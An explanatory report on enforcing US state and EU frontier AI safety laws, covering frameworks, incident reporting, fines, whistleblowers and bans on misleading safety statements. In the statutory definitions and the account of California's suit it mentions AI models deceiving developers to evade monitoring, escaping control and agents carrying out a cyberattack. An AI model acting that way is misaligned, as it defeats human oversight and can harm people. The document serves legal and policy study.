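# Enforcing AI safety law: civil penalties, whistleblower protection and penalties for misleading safety statements

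## What does enforcing an AI safety law involve?

Enforcing an AI safety law means finding out whether a company that builds advanced AI models has broken a legal safety duty, proving it in court, and imposing some consequence on the company. These duties are recent. California's governor signed the first American statute of this kind on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute is officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but most people call it by its bill number, SB 53. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) is that state's counterpart and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed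 in 2026, and its central duties start on January 1, 2028.

The three laws share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, and long passages are identical. Only California's is in force in late 2026, so this section describes that law and notes where the other two differ.

### Who has to comply, and with what

The laws classify developers by training computation and revenue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. *Frontier AI safety regulations*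 (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that California and EU law govern.

Most of the heavier duties in SB 53 apply to large developers, and only they face its civil penalty, a fine paid to the state that does not require a criminal conviction. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue still breaks the law if it publishes a false statement about catastrophic risk, but the penalty does not apply to it.

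These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escape the control of its developer or user. A chatbot giving one person dangerous medical advice falls outside the definition, however bad the result, as does a collapse in a company's share price.

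The central duty is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards against those dangers, the use of outside testers, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the risks of using the model inside the company. SB 53 does not prescribe the tests. Each developer sets its own standard, and the state can penalise it for falling short of it. The developer may rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

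A large developer must also publish a transparency report when or before it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. The developer must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of its models every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It must also report critical safety incidents, which include losing control of a model, where this causes death or injury, and a model using deception to evade its developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days from discovery to report an incident, while the New York and Illinois legislatures each set a limit of 72 hours. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or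 serious injury.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. A statement is materially misleading if it leaves a false impression on a point that would matter to the people relying on it.

The European Union regulates many of the same companies under its AI Act, which has a lower computing threshold of 10^25 operations. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a developer can comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice or by showing through other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements. The European AI Office was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

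### A skipped test

Dunmore, an invented company, is a large frontier developer based in California. In its framework, Dunmore promises that before it releases any new model, an outside laboratory will test whether the model can help a person without specialist training make a biological weapon. It also promises to hold back any model that exceeds a stated threshold. Promises based on such thresholds are common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, and METR's original August 2024 study found capability thresholds in every policy it examined.

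Dunmore's next model is running late, and a competitor is about to launch. The outside test would take five weeks, so a vice-president decides to skip it. The model comes out on schedule, and nobody is hurt.

Dunmore has now broken SB 53 by failing to comply with its own framework. It also has to publish a transparency report. If Dunmore admits in the report that it never ran the test, it discloses its own violation. If it leaves out the risk assessment, the report would probably be non-compliant, which is also a violation. If it claims that it assessed the model in line with the framework, it breaks the ban on misleading statements. Without that ban, a developer could publish whatever reassured people, and readers would learn very little from the report. The ban lets an investigator check every sentence about compliance against the company's internal records and treat a mismatch as a violation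 in its own right.

Dunmore takes the last course and writes that it "completed all pre-release evaluations".

Hardly anyone outside Dunmore could notice the skipped test. Readers of the report see a sentence like the one in the previous report. The outside laboratory knows that it received no model, but it may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and it cannot be sure that Dunmore didn't hire someone else. The state's incident-reporting system wouldn't catch the omission, because a skipped test is not a critical safety incident. Akerman, a law firm, observes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

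Illinois is the exception, because from 2028 a large developer there must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions, and must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats this as a shift from making companies document their risk management to making them demonstrate that it works. An auditor would ask Dunmore for the test results and find none, but because the audit is annual, this might happen many months after the release.

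**Who could report it?** Dunmore's own staff know about it, especially the engineer who was supposed to send the model to the laboratory. She is a "covered employee" under California law because she is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager with the power to investigate, and Dunmore must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company may not dismiss her, demote her or otherwise retaliate against her for reporting, and it may not use a contract to keep her quiet.

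This kind of protection makes it less risky for someone who already has evidence to come forward, which raises the chance that the state learns about the test at all. New York's act has no such section. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares frontier AI frameworks and finds that most protect whistleblowers, with New York's act as one of two exceptions.

**Who investigates?** The engineer's report reaches the Attorney General, the state's chief lawyer, whose office can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony. A subpoena can be broad. In one from August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce documents and records about an intrusion that July, and defined "OpenAI" to include six named entities and their employees, officers, agents and board members. An investigator would want Dunmore's testing logs, the messages between the safety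 team and the vice-president, the notes of the release decision and every past version of the framework. If Dunmore blacked out parts of its published report, SB 53 requires it to keep the unredacted information for five years, so that should still exist.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty. A Sacramento resident cannot, nor can a rival company that did pay for the test. New York and Illinois expressly decline to create a private right of action, which would let ordinary people sue over a violation. The decision to bring a case therefore rests with a single office in each state, which has many other duties. If Dunmore fires the engineer, however, she can sue over the retaliation herself under SB 53.

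The state must first prove that Dunmore is a large frontier developer, using the company's computing records and accounts. It must then prove that the framework contained the promise and that Dunmore broke it. It does not have to show that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed. In a civil case, the state ordinarily has to persuade the court only that its account is more likely true than not.

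Much would depend on the wording. A court can enforce a promise that says "will have an outside laboratory test", but might not be able to enforce "will conduct evaluations as appropriate". Developers write these documents themselves, so they have a reason to prefer the vaguer phrasing. Dunmore might also argue that an automated quiz its own staff ran one afternoon was equivalent to the outside test, or that it had changed its framework. On a plain reading of SB 53, Dunmore could have adopted a new framework that omitted the test the day before release, then published it, with reasons, almost a month later. That would have been embarrassing but lawful, because the statute penalises departing from the framework in force.

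The false statement must be proved separately. A statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances is not a violation, so Dunmore will say that whoever drafted the report honestly believed the test had gone ahead. The messages to and from the vice-president are important evidence of this. Good faith is a defence only to the charge about the statement, because the clause that penalises a developer for breaking its own framework has no equivalent exception.

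### What a court can order

If the state wins, the court sets a civil penalty based on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation in California. Without this penalty, Dunmore would lose only some of its reputation, even if an engineer reported the violation, an investigator confirmed it and a judge agreed.

A civil penalty is money paid to the state, and a court can impose it even when nobody has been harmed. It differs from both criminal punishment and damages. Criminal punishment requires a prosecution and proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it can send individuals to prison. SB 53 creates no crime, so the vice-president can't be prosecuted under it. Damages compensate victims for what they lost. Dunmore's release has no victims so far, and any who emerged would have to sue under another law. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025)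 notes that SB 53 creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. This may be the remedy that matters most to the public, who would want Dunmore to run the test or withdraw the model until it has. But SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. The statute mentions injunctions for retaliation against employees, but not for failing to follow a safety framework. To get an order about the model itself, the Attorney General would have to use another law, which SB 53 permits because it leaves existing remedies intact. California took this approach when it sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about interference with rights the community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues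 OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, as well as civil penalties, the return of improperly obtained money, and disgorgement (the surrender of profits).

### Why such cases are hard to bring

Dunmore's case went smoothly because the engineer spoke. Without her, the state would have had a published report, no reason to doubt it, and no routine access to anything else. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions from the road even if the factory skips its own checks, but the trace of a skipped AI test is a missing file on a company server.

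In its suit against OpenAI, California alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after disclosing 27 publicly. The complaint says the true extent of the violations remains unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI answers that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has decided who is right, but if the figures are correct, the higher count emerged only through an investigation. The public also sees little of what developers report to California under SB 53. Incident reports and internal-risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the yearly public account, due from January 2027, gives only anonymised totals. This confidentiality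 is reasonable in that a detailed incident report could help an attacker, but it also prevents journalists and academics from checking the reports for gaps.

Once the state has the documents, it needs someone who can understand them. A state lawyer cannot tell from a close reading of the framework whether Dunmore's afternoon quiz was a fair substitute for five weeks of laboratory testing, because the answer depends on biology and on how to draw out what a model can do. The people best placed to judge often work for AI developers or depend on them for access to models. Illinois has tried to address this in its audit rules, which require auditors to have access to technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, bar auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, and prohibit payment that depends on the findings.

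Enforcement is also slow. California filed its suit about four months after the July attack, which is quick for litigation of this size, but a judgment could be years away. A company that expects a penalty may change its behavior in advance, but the penalty cannot undo a release. The worst outcomes these laws address, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured in one incident, could happen while lawyers are still arguing over which documents Dunmore must hand over. Mandatory incident reports would seldom give earlier warning, because most reportable events involve harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which a company must report even if nobody has been hurt, provided the company detects it.

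## What fines do current laws allow, and for what conduct?

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York and Illinois set the same limit for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

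The three American penalty clauses are short and very similar. California's, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, is two sentences long. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) lists the same punishable acts almost word for word but sets a higher maximum fine for later violations. The Illinois General Assembly adopted New York's amounts and added missing an audit to the list of punishable acts.

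| Law | Maximum fine | Punishable acts | Who can bring the case | Private right of action | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Missing or non-compliant documents; false or misleading statements; unreported incidents; breaking the developer's own framework | Attorney General | None for the fine; employees can sue over retaliation | January 1, 2026 |
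| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same four acts | Attorney General | None | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to register | The same four acts, and failing to have the annual audit | Attorney General; the state emergency agency for the daily penalty | None | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
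| EU, AI Act Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models; withholding or misstating information; refusing access for an evaluation; ignoring a measure the Commission requests | European Commission | None in Article 101 | August 2, 2026 |

The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act delays only the framework and audit requirements until 2028. Its sections on incident reports and misleading statements have no later start date, so on a plain reading they bind developers a year before the framework requirement does.

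Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently, a condition that the American state laws do not contain. The Commission imposes the fine itself, whereas a state attorney general must first persuade a judge. The company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, lower or raise the fine.

### The four acts that SB 53 punishes

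SB 53's fine applies to a large frontier developer that:

1. fails to publish a required document or send it to the state, or produces one that does not meet the law's requirements;
2. makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework;
3. fails to report a critical safety incident;
4. fails to comply with its own framework.

The list leaves out some conduct that the same statute forbids. It doesn't cover retaliation against an employee, and no item clearly covers a developer that deletes the unredacted records it must keep.

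More importantly, SB 53 sets no fine for releasing a dangerous model. Suppose a developer publishes a framework with a very high danger threshold and only a few tests, and follows it exactly. Its model then helps someone make a nerve agent that kills 60 people. If the developer reports this on time and has made no misleading statements, it owes nothing under SB 53.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September hearing. SB 53 dropped that prohibition and relies on disclosure, so its fine applies when a company hides a risk or breaks a promise about it.

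### Which incidents a developer must report

The state can fine a developer for an unreported incident only if the event fits the statute's definition. The California Legislature defines a critical safety incident as any of these events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or the alteration or theft of them, if somebody is killed or physically hurt as a result;
- harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
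- a frontier model escaping control and "causing death or bodily injury";
- a model deceiving its developer in order to "subvert the controls or monitoring", if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Many serious events need not be reported to California. A foreign intelligence service that copies a frontier model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, but the developer does not have to report the copying, because the copying itself injures nobody. The developer also does not have to report an agent that escapes its control and destroys $200 million of another company's equipment. A loss of control must be reported only if it kills or injures someone, and property damage alone must be reported only above $1 billion, the figure in the definition of catastrophic risk.

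The same reasoning applies to the July 2026 cyberattack by OpenAI's agents. SB 53 would require OpenAI to report the attack only if it injured someone or caused damage on that scale, or if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An earlier draft of the bill was broader, according to the committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). That draft covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. It also covered losses of control that damaged only property, and any deception of the developer outside a test, with no need to show that catastrophic risk had risen. The legislature narrowed all of these provisions by September, but it broadened the law in one respect by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to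 more than 50.

With the narrower definition, the state's emergency office doesn't have to read about every minor security breach, and developers don't have to argue over whether a small event counted. But incidents in which weights are stolen or an agent escapes and nobody is hurt are the most likely to give the state warning before a disaster, and under the final text California may learn about them from the press.

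The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 keeps part of the wider wording in its own definition of a critical safety incident. That definition includes the theft of model weights where it damages property, and it also applies to models below the computing threshold. Because the definition helps determine which employees are protected, an engineer who guards against such thefts can be a covered employee even though her employer would not have to report the theft.

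### What counts as one violation?

None of the three state laws defines "violation", although the maximum fine depends on how violations are counted. Suppose Dunmore, the invented developer that skipped a promised outside test, skips it for three models, and each model stays on the market for 90 days before the state finds out. If a court counts broken promises, there is one violation and the limit is $1 million. If it counts models, there are three violations and the limit is $3 million, and if it counts each day that each model was available, there are 270 violations and the limit is $270 million.

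Those figures cover only Dunmore's failure to follow its framework. Dunmore also claimed in each transparency report that it had completed its evaluations, and SB 53 lists false statements as a separate violation. Three false statements could add as much as $3 million in fines.

Dunmore's lawyers would argue that the company's conduct counts as one violation. The statute punishes a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", which can describe a single continuing failure, however many promises the company broke. The lawyers could add that legislatures say so explicitly when they want a daily penalty. In Illinois, the penalty for failing to register is $1,000 "for each day", but the main fine in the same act has no such words. Courts often treat such a contrast as deliberate, though the Illinois wording is weak evidence of what California's legislature meant.

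The state would have good arguments too. SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. It also requires a separate transparency report for each new model, so it treats models one at a time. And California's Supreme Court has counted violations under a law that, like SB 53, did not define the term. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the court counted one violation of a false-advertising law for each customer the sellers had deceived.

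Counting violations by model seems to fit SB 53 best. A court could count them by day only by adding words that the legislature left out. Counting them by deceived reader, as in *Jayhill*, would allow an absurd fine of up to $10 billion if a report on a public website deceived 10,000 people. A judge would probably choose a unit that leads to a smaller maximum.

Even if the number of violations were settled, the size of the fine would be hard to predict. SB 53 makes it depend on "the severity of the violation" but lists no factors for measuring severity, such as the company's profit, wealth or past conduct, so a court could impose anything from a few thousand dollars to the full $1 million.

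New York and Illinois also triple the limit for a "subsequent" violation, but neither specifies whether this means one that follows an earlier violation or one that follows an earlier court finding. If Dunmore's three skipped tests reach court together, a judge might treat the earliest as the first violation and the other two as subsequent, for a total limit of $7 million. Another judge might decide that a violation is subsequent only if a court has already found an earlier one, which would make the total limit $3 million.

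The EU largely avoids the problem of counting violations. The Commission sets fines under a percentage ceiling and must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It can therefore impose a larger fine for a 90-day breach than for a one-day breach without deciding whether the longer one counts as 90 separate violations.

### How the amounts came down

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. If a developer's violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or put the public in imminent danger, a court could have fined it up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model with $100 million of computing costs, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have let the Attorney General seek injunctions and punitive damages, which SB 53's penalty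 clause does not mention.

In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He said it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, while smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He did not reject punishment, writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, tried again with SB 53. The July 2025 draft left the amount of the fine blank. Later versions set fines that rose with the seriousness of the violation, up to $10 million, and would have required annual audits from 2030. Amendments on September 5 replaced the scale with a single limit of $1 million and removed the audits. The committee's September analysis attributes the changes to opponents' concerns and calls the new enforcement terms "much more lenient" than those in SB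 1047. Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

New York's limits for first and repeat violations fell by 90%, as California's maximum did. The RAISE Act, as first passed by the state legislature in 2025, set a limit of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, plus $10,000 for each violation of a whistleblower section. New York's governor can ask for amendments to a bill before signing it (MultiState, 2025). The amended act, which Davis Wright Tremaine identifies as S.8828, has limits of $1 million and $3 million and no whistleblower section.

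The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told the committee that even the reduced fine of $1 million was excessive "for a possible paperwork error" and might punish companies that had acted in good faith. They wanted the state to focus on material failures. They also asked for a right to cure, which would give a company at least 60 days to fix a violation and avoid the fine. They complained that a company might not know all the facts of an incident within the 15 days SB 53 allows for reporting it.

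The complaint about the deadline is weak, because an initial report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, and the developer may amend it later. The complaint about paperwork is better founded. SB 53 bans false statements only if they are material, but its rule on documents has no such limit, so the state could in theory sue over a trivial omission. A court has to consider severity, though, so the fine for a missing contact address should be far below $1 million.

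A right to cure would deal sensibly with a missing address, but it would make the law almost useless against Dunmore. The company could skip the outside test, release its model on time, and run the test only if someone reported the violation. By then the public might have been using the model for months, and Dunmore would have gained the early launch without a penalty. Limiting the right to errors that affect nobody's safety would avoid this problem and still meet much of the business groups' objection.

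Anthropic argued in its letter supporting SB 53 that without the bill, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. On this view, the fine protects a company that keeps its promises from a rival that saves time by breaking them. That is a good reason to have a fine, but it doesn't settle the amount, because the fine works only if it costs the rival more than it saves by breaking its promises.

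The debate was less heated by 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported, and it passed the state House unanimously, with only five senators voting against it. The companies may have welcomed a law similar to those they already had to follow. Their support also suggests they did not see fines of this size as a serious threat.

SB 53 does not provide for any review of its fines, so no official has to report whether the $1 million maximum has kept up with inflation or the industry's growth. From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this annual review does not cover the maximum fine or the definition of a critical safety incident.

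### What the Illinois audit adds

In Illinois, failing to get the annual independent audit is a fifth punishable violation. The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the act, which sets the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. It doesn't cover the sections on incident reporting or whistleblowers. An auditor could therefore find that Dunmore had skipped its outside test, but would have no duty to check whether it had failed to report a death.

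The auditor must describe any deviations, state whether the developer has "substantially complied", and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. An unfavorable report is not itself a violation, but it gives the Attorney General a signed account of what went wrong, which is far more than California's Attorney General would have at the start of a case.

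The act limits what the state sees. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and must send the redacted copy to the Attorney General. The developer may redact the report even if the Attorney General asks for access to it, so seeing the redacted parts would probably take a subpoena. The developer may also stop the auditor from taking notes or copying documents, and may require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises. These rules protect trade secrets and model security, but they make it harder for an auditor to compare what the company said at different times.

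Qualified auditors may be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the independence the act requires. The firm advises developers to start looking for auditors well before 2028.

A company that expects a damaging report could also refuse the audit. It would risk a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million in each later year, which might be cheaper than a report that exposed several violations at once. But the refusal would be easy to notice because no report would appear on the company's website.

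The act also sets a small daily penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement. From 2027, a large frontier developer must file one naming its owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois. The state's emergency agency can charge $1,000 for each day without a statement, or $365,000 for a full year. Developers must also share the agency's costs of running the scheme, which gives Illinois money for supervision that doesn't depend on winning cases. Fines won by the Attorney General go into a fund connected with that office.

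### Federal bills and the state laws

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

A bill before Congress would impose a much heavier penalty than any of the state laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing scheme run by the Department of Energy, and bar them from deploying a system until they complied. Violators would pay at least $1 million per day, so a 90-day violation would cost at least $90 million, with no dispute over how to count. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

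The president has less power over state law than Congress does. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force must persuade a judge that federal law or the Constitution overrides it. Another executive order, in June 2026, created what Latham & Watkins describes as a voluntary federal review of new frontier models. A developer can participate and still publish everything that SB 53 requires, so the review gives a court little reason to set the state law aside.

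SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true even without this provision. More unusually, it does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A defence agency that hired a developer and required secrecy about a model's risks might therefore be able to prevent a disclosure that California law would otherwise require.

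California and Illinois also let a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state one if state officials have approved it as equivalent. California allows this only for incident reporting. Illinois allows it for the whole act, but Morrison Foerster notes that the federal standard must include independent audits, a condition that neither California nor New York imposes. The voluntary review does not appear to meet that condition. The approved standard can be a law or a guidance document. A developer that chooses to follow it and then fails to meet it violates state law, so optional federal guidance would become binding on that developer.

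## When is a safety statement unlawfully false or misleading?

SB 53 prohibits developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their own frameworks if the error would matter to the people relying on the statement. A developer is not liable if it spoke honestly and had reasonable grounds for what it said.

The rule is in section 22757.12(e) of California's Business and Professions Code. The legislature did not define "misleading", "materially" or "good faith", so a court would probably take their meanings from advertising and securities law, where judges have argued over the same words for decades.

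### The elements of the ban

The rule about catastrophic risk and its management binds every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, while the rule about frameworks binds only large ones.

The ban applies only to statements by the developer. It doesn't cover a trade association that plays down the dangers of AI, or an outside laboratory that exaggerates the quality of its tests. A chief executive who makes a claim on a podcast is probably speaking for the company. An engineer's online post is a harder case, and the answer might depend on whether the company had authorised her to discuss safety in public.

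The ban applies to statements whatever the document or audience. It covers a transparency report and, on its plain wording, a sales pitch, testimony to a legislature and the confidential risk summaries that a large developer sends to the state.

Its subject matter is much narrower. A developer can lie about how its chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers, or about a competitor's models, without breaking this rule. The rule about frameworks covers somewhat more, since a framework must address topics such as internal governance and the security of model weights. If a large developer falsely claims to have followed its framework's rules on who can copy the weights, the state does not have to show that the claim relates to a possible disaster.

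Dunmore, the invented developer that skipped a promised outside test for biological risk, wrote that it had "completed all pre-release evaluations", which is false. A statement can also be misleading when every fact in it is correct. Suppose Dunmore had written that "we evaluated the model for biological risk before release". That would be literally true, because its staff ran an automated quiz one afternoon. But it would mislead anyone who had read Dunmore's framework, because they would take it to mean that the promised test had been done.

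The error must also be material. In securities cases, courts ask whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider the fact important. SB 53 is not written for investors, so a court would first have to decide whose judgment counts. The act's findings suggest that it is the judgment of officials and the public, because they describe reporting as a way to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. Neither group would care about a release date that is wrong by a day, but a skipped test for biological weapons would matter to both. Most users never open a transparency report, but officials may rely on it when they decide whether to investigate.

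To qualify for the good-faith exception, a developer must have made the statement honestly, and the statement must have been reasonable in the circumstances. The ban therefore covers careless statements as well as lies. Suppose Dunmore's communications manager sincerely believed that the outside test had happened but never asked anyone. She was honest but probably not reasonable. If she had asked the head of testing and received a convincing but forged certificate, she would have been both honest and reasonable.

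The legislature added this exception late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The act does not specify who must prove good faith. A court would probably put the burden on the developer, because the developer claims the exception and holds most of the evidence.

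### New York, Illinois and the EU

The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), section 1421 of the state's General Business Law, has the same ban and exception in its fourth subdivision. The Illinois General Assembly put them in section 10(f) of its act. Illinois also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". A researcher could then use software to compare a developer's claims about successive models, which is one of the few ways an outsider can notice an inconsistency.

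By contrast, Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The rule covers only what a developer tells the Commission, so a false claim on Dunmore's website would not trigger it. But it is stricter about omissions. If the Commission asks for all of Dunmore's test results and Dunmore sends four out of five, the answer is incomplete regardless of the impression it created.

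### What changes if the state must prove intent

New York originally chose a different rule. Its governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and an amendment replacing it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the repealed text, which still appears in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, a large developer "shall not knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about its required documents.

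The old text was stricter in some ways. It explicitly covered omissions, and because "materially" applied only to "misleading", it arguably banned even trivial falsehoods if the developer knew about them. But the word "knowingly" would have made many cases much harder to win.

Suppose Dunmore skipped the outside test by accident. The engineer responsible for sending the model to the laboratory went on leave, her replacement didn't know about the task, and the communications manager copied a sentence from the previous report. The sentence is false, and it misinforms the public as much as a lie would. Under the repealed text, Dunmore would have done nothing wrong, because no one knew the sentence was false. Under the current laws of California and New York, it would have to explain why it was reasonable to publish a safety claim without checking it.

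In the original story, the vice-president knew that no test had been run, but he did not write the report. If the law required knowledge, the state would have to show that he read the draft or persuade the court to treat his knowledge as the company's. Dunmore would then have an incentive to keep the people who write its reports away from the people who run its tests. The current rule encourages the opposite, because the company has a defence if the writer asks and checks.

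An intent requirement protects developers that make honest mistakes, and it would make their lawyers less nervous about candour, but the good-faith exception already provides most of that protection. It excludes only honest mistakes made without reasonable care.

### Older laws that cover the same statements

Several older laws cover safety claims that SB 53 misses. They protect different audiences and have different requirements about the speaker's state of mind.

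| Law | Statements it covers | State of mind | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois act | A developer's statements about catastrophic risk or its framework | No proof of intent; honest and reasonable statements are exempt | Only if the remaining statement is misleading |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Information supplied to the Commission on request | Intent or negligence | Incomplete answers |
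| FTC Act, section 5 | Claims to consumers | No proof of intent | Omissions likely to mislead |
| Rule 10b-5 | Statements connected with buying or selling securities | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | Half-truths, but not silence |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Business practices, including claims to the public | No proof of intent for deception | Omissions likely to deceive |
| Federal false-statements statute | Statements to the federal government | Knowing and wilful | Concealment of facts the speaker had to disclose |

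Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. An advertisement that calls a model "proven safe" can therefore be unlawful if the developer ran no tests, even if the model later turns out to be harmless. Section 5's main weakness is that the FTC usually can't obtain a civil penalty for a first violation. It can order a company to stop and seek penalties if the company disobeys.

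Rule 10b-5, a federal securities regulation, bans untrue statements of material fact and misleading half-truths in connection with buying or selling securities. It applies to private companies that sell shares as well as to listed ones. Investors can sue under it for their losses, which could be far larger than any fine under SB 53 if a false safety claim inflated the value of a major developer. But investors must prove that the company intended to deceive them, although most courts also accept proof that it was reckless.

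Lying to the federal government can be a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. If Dunmore's vice-president told a federal agency that the outside test had taken place, knowing it had not, he could be prosecuted personally, which SB 53 does not provide for. The federal statute does not ordinarily apply to a report sent only to California.

State consumer law is probably the most flexible of these tools. California's Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive business practices, and the state relied on it in its November suit against OpenAI. It also covers "unlawful" practices, so a violation of another statute can be the basis of a claim. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) explains that California enforces its law on AI training data this way because that law has no penalty clause of its own. The Attorney General could try the same approach against a frontier developer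 with less than $500 million in revenue. SB 53 forbids such developers to mislead the public but does not fine them for it. The developer would reasonably reply that the legislature spared smaller companies deliberately, but the state would have the better argument because SB 53 expressly preserves existing remedies.

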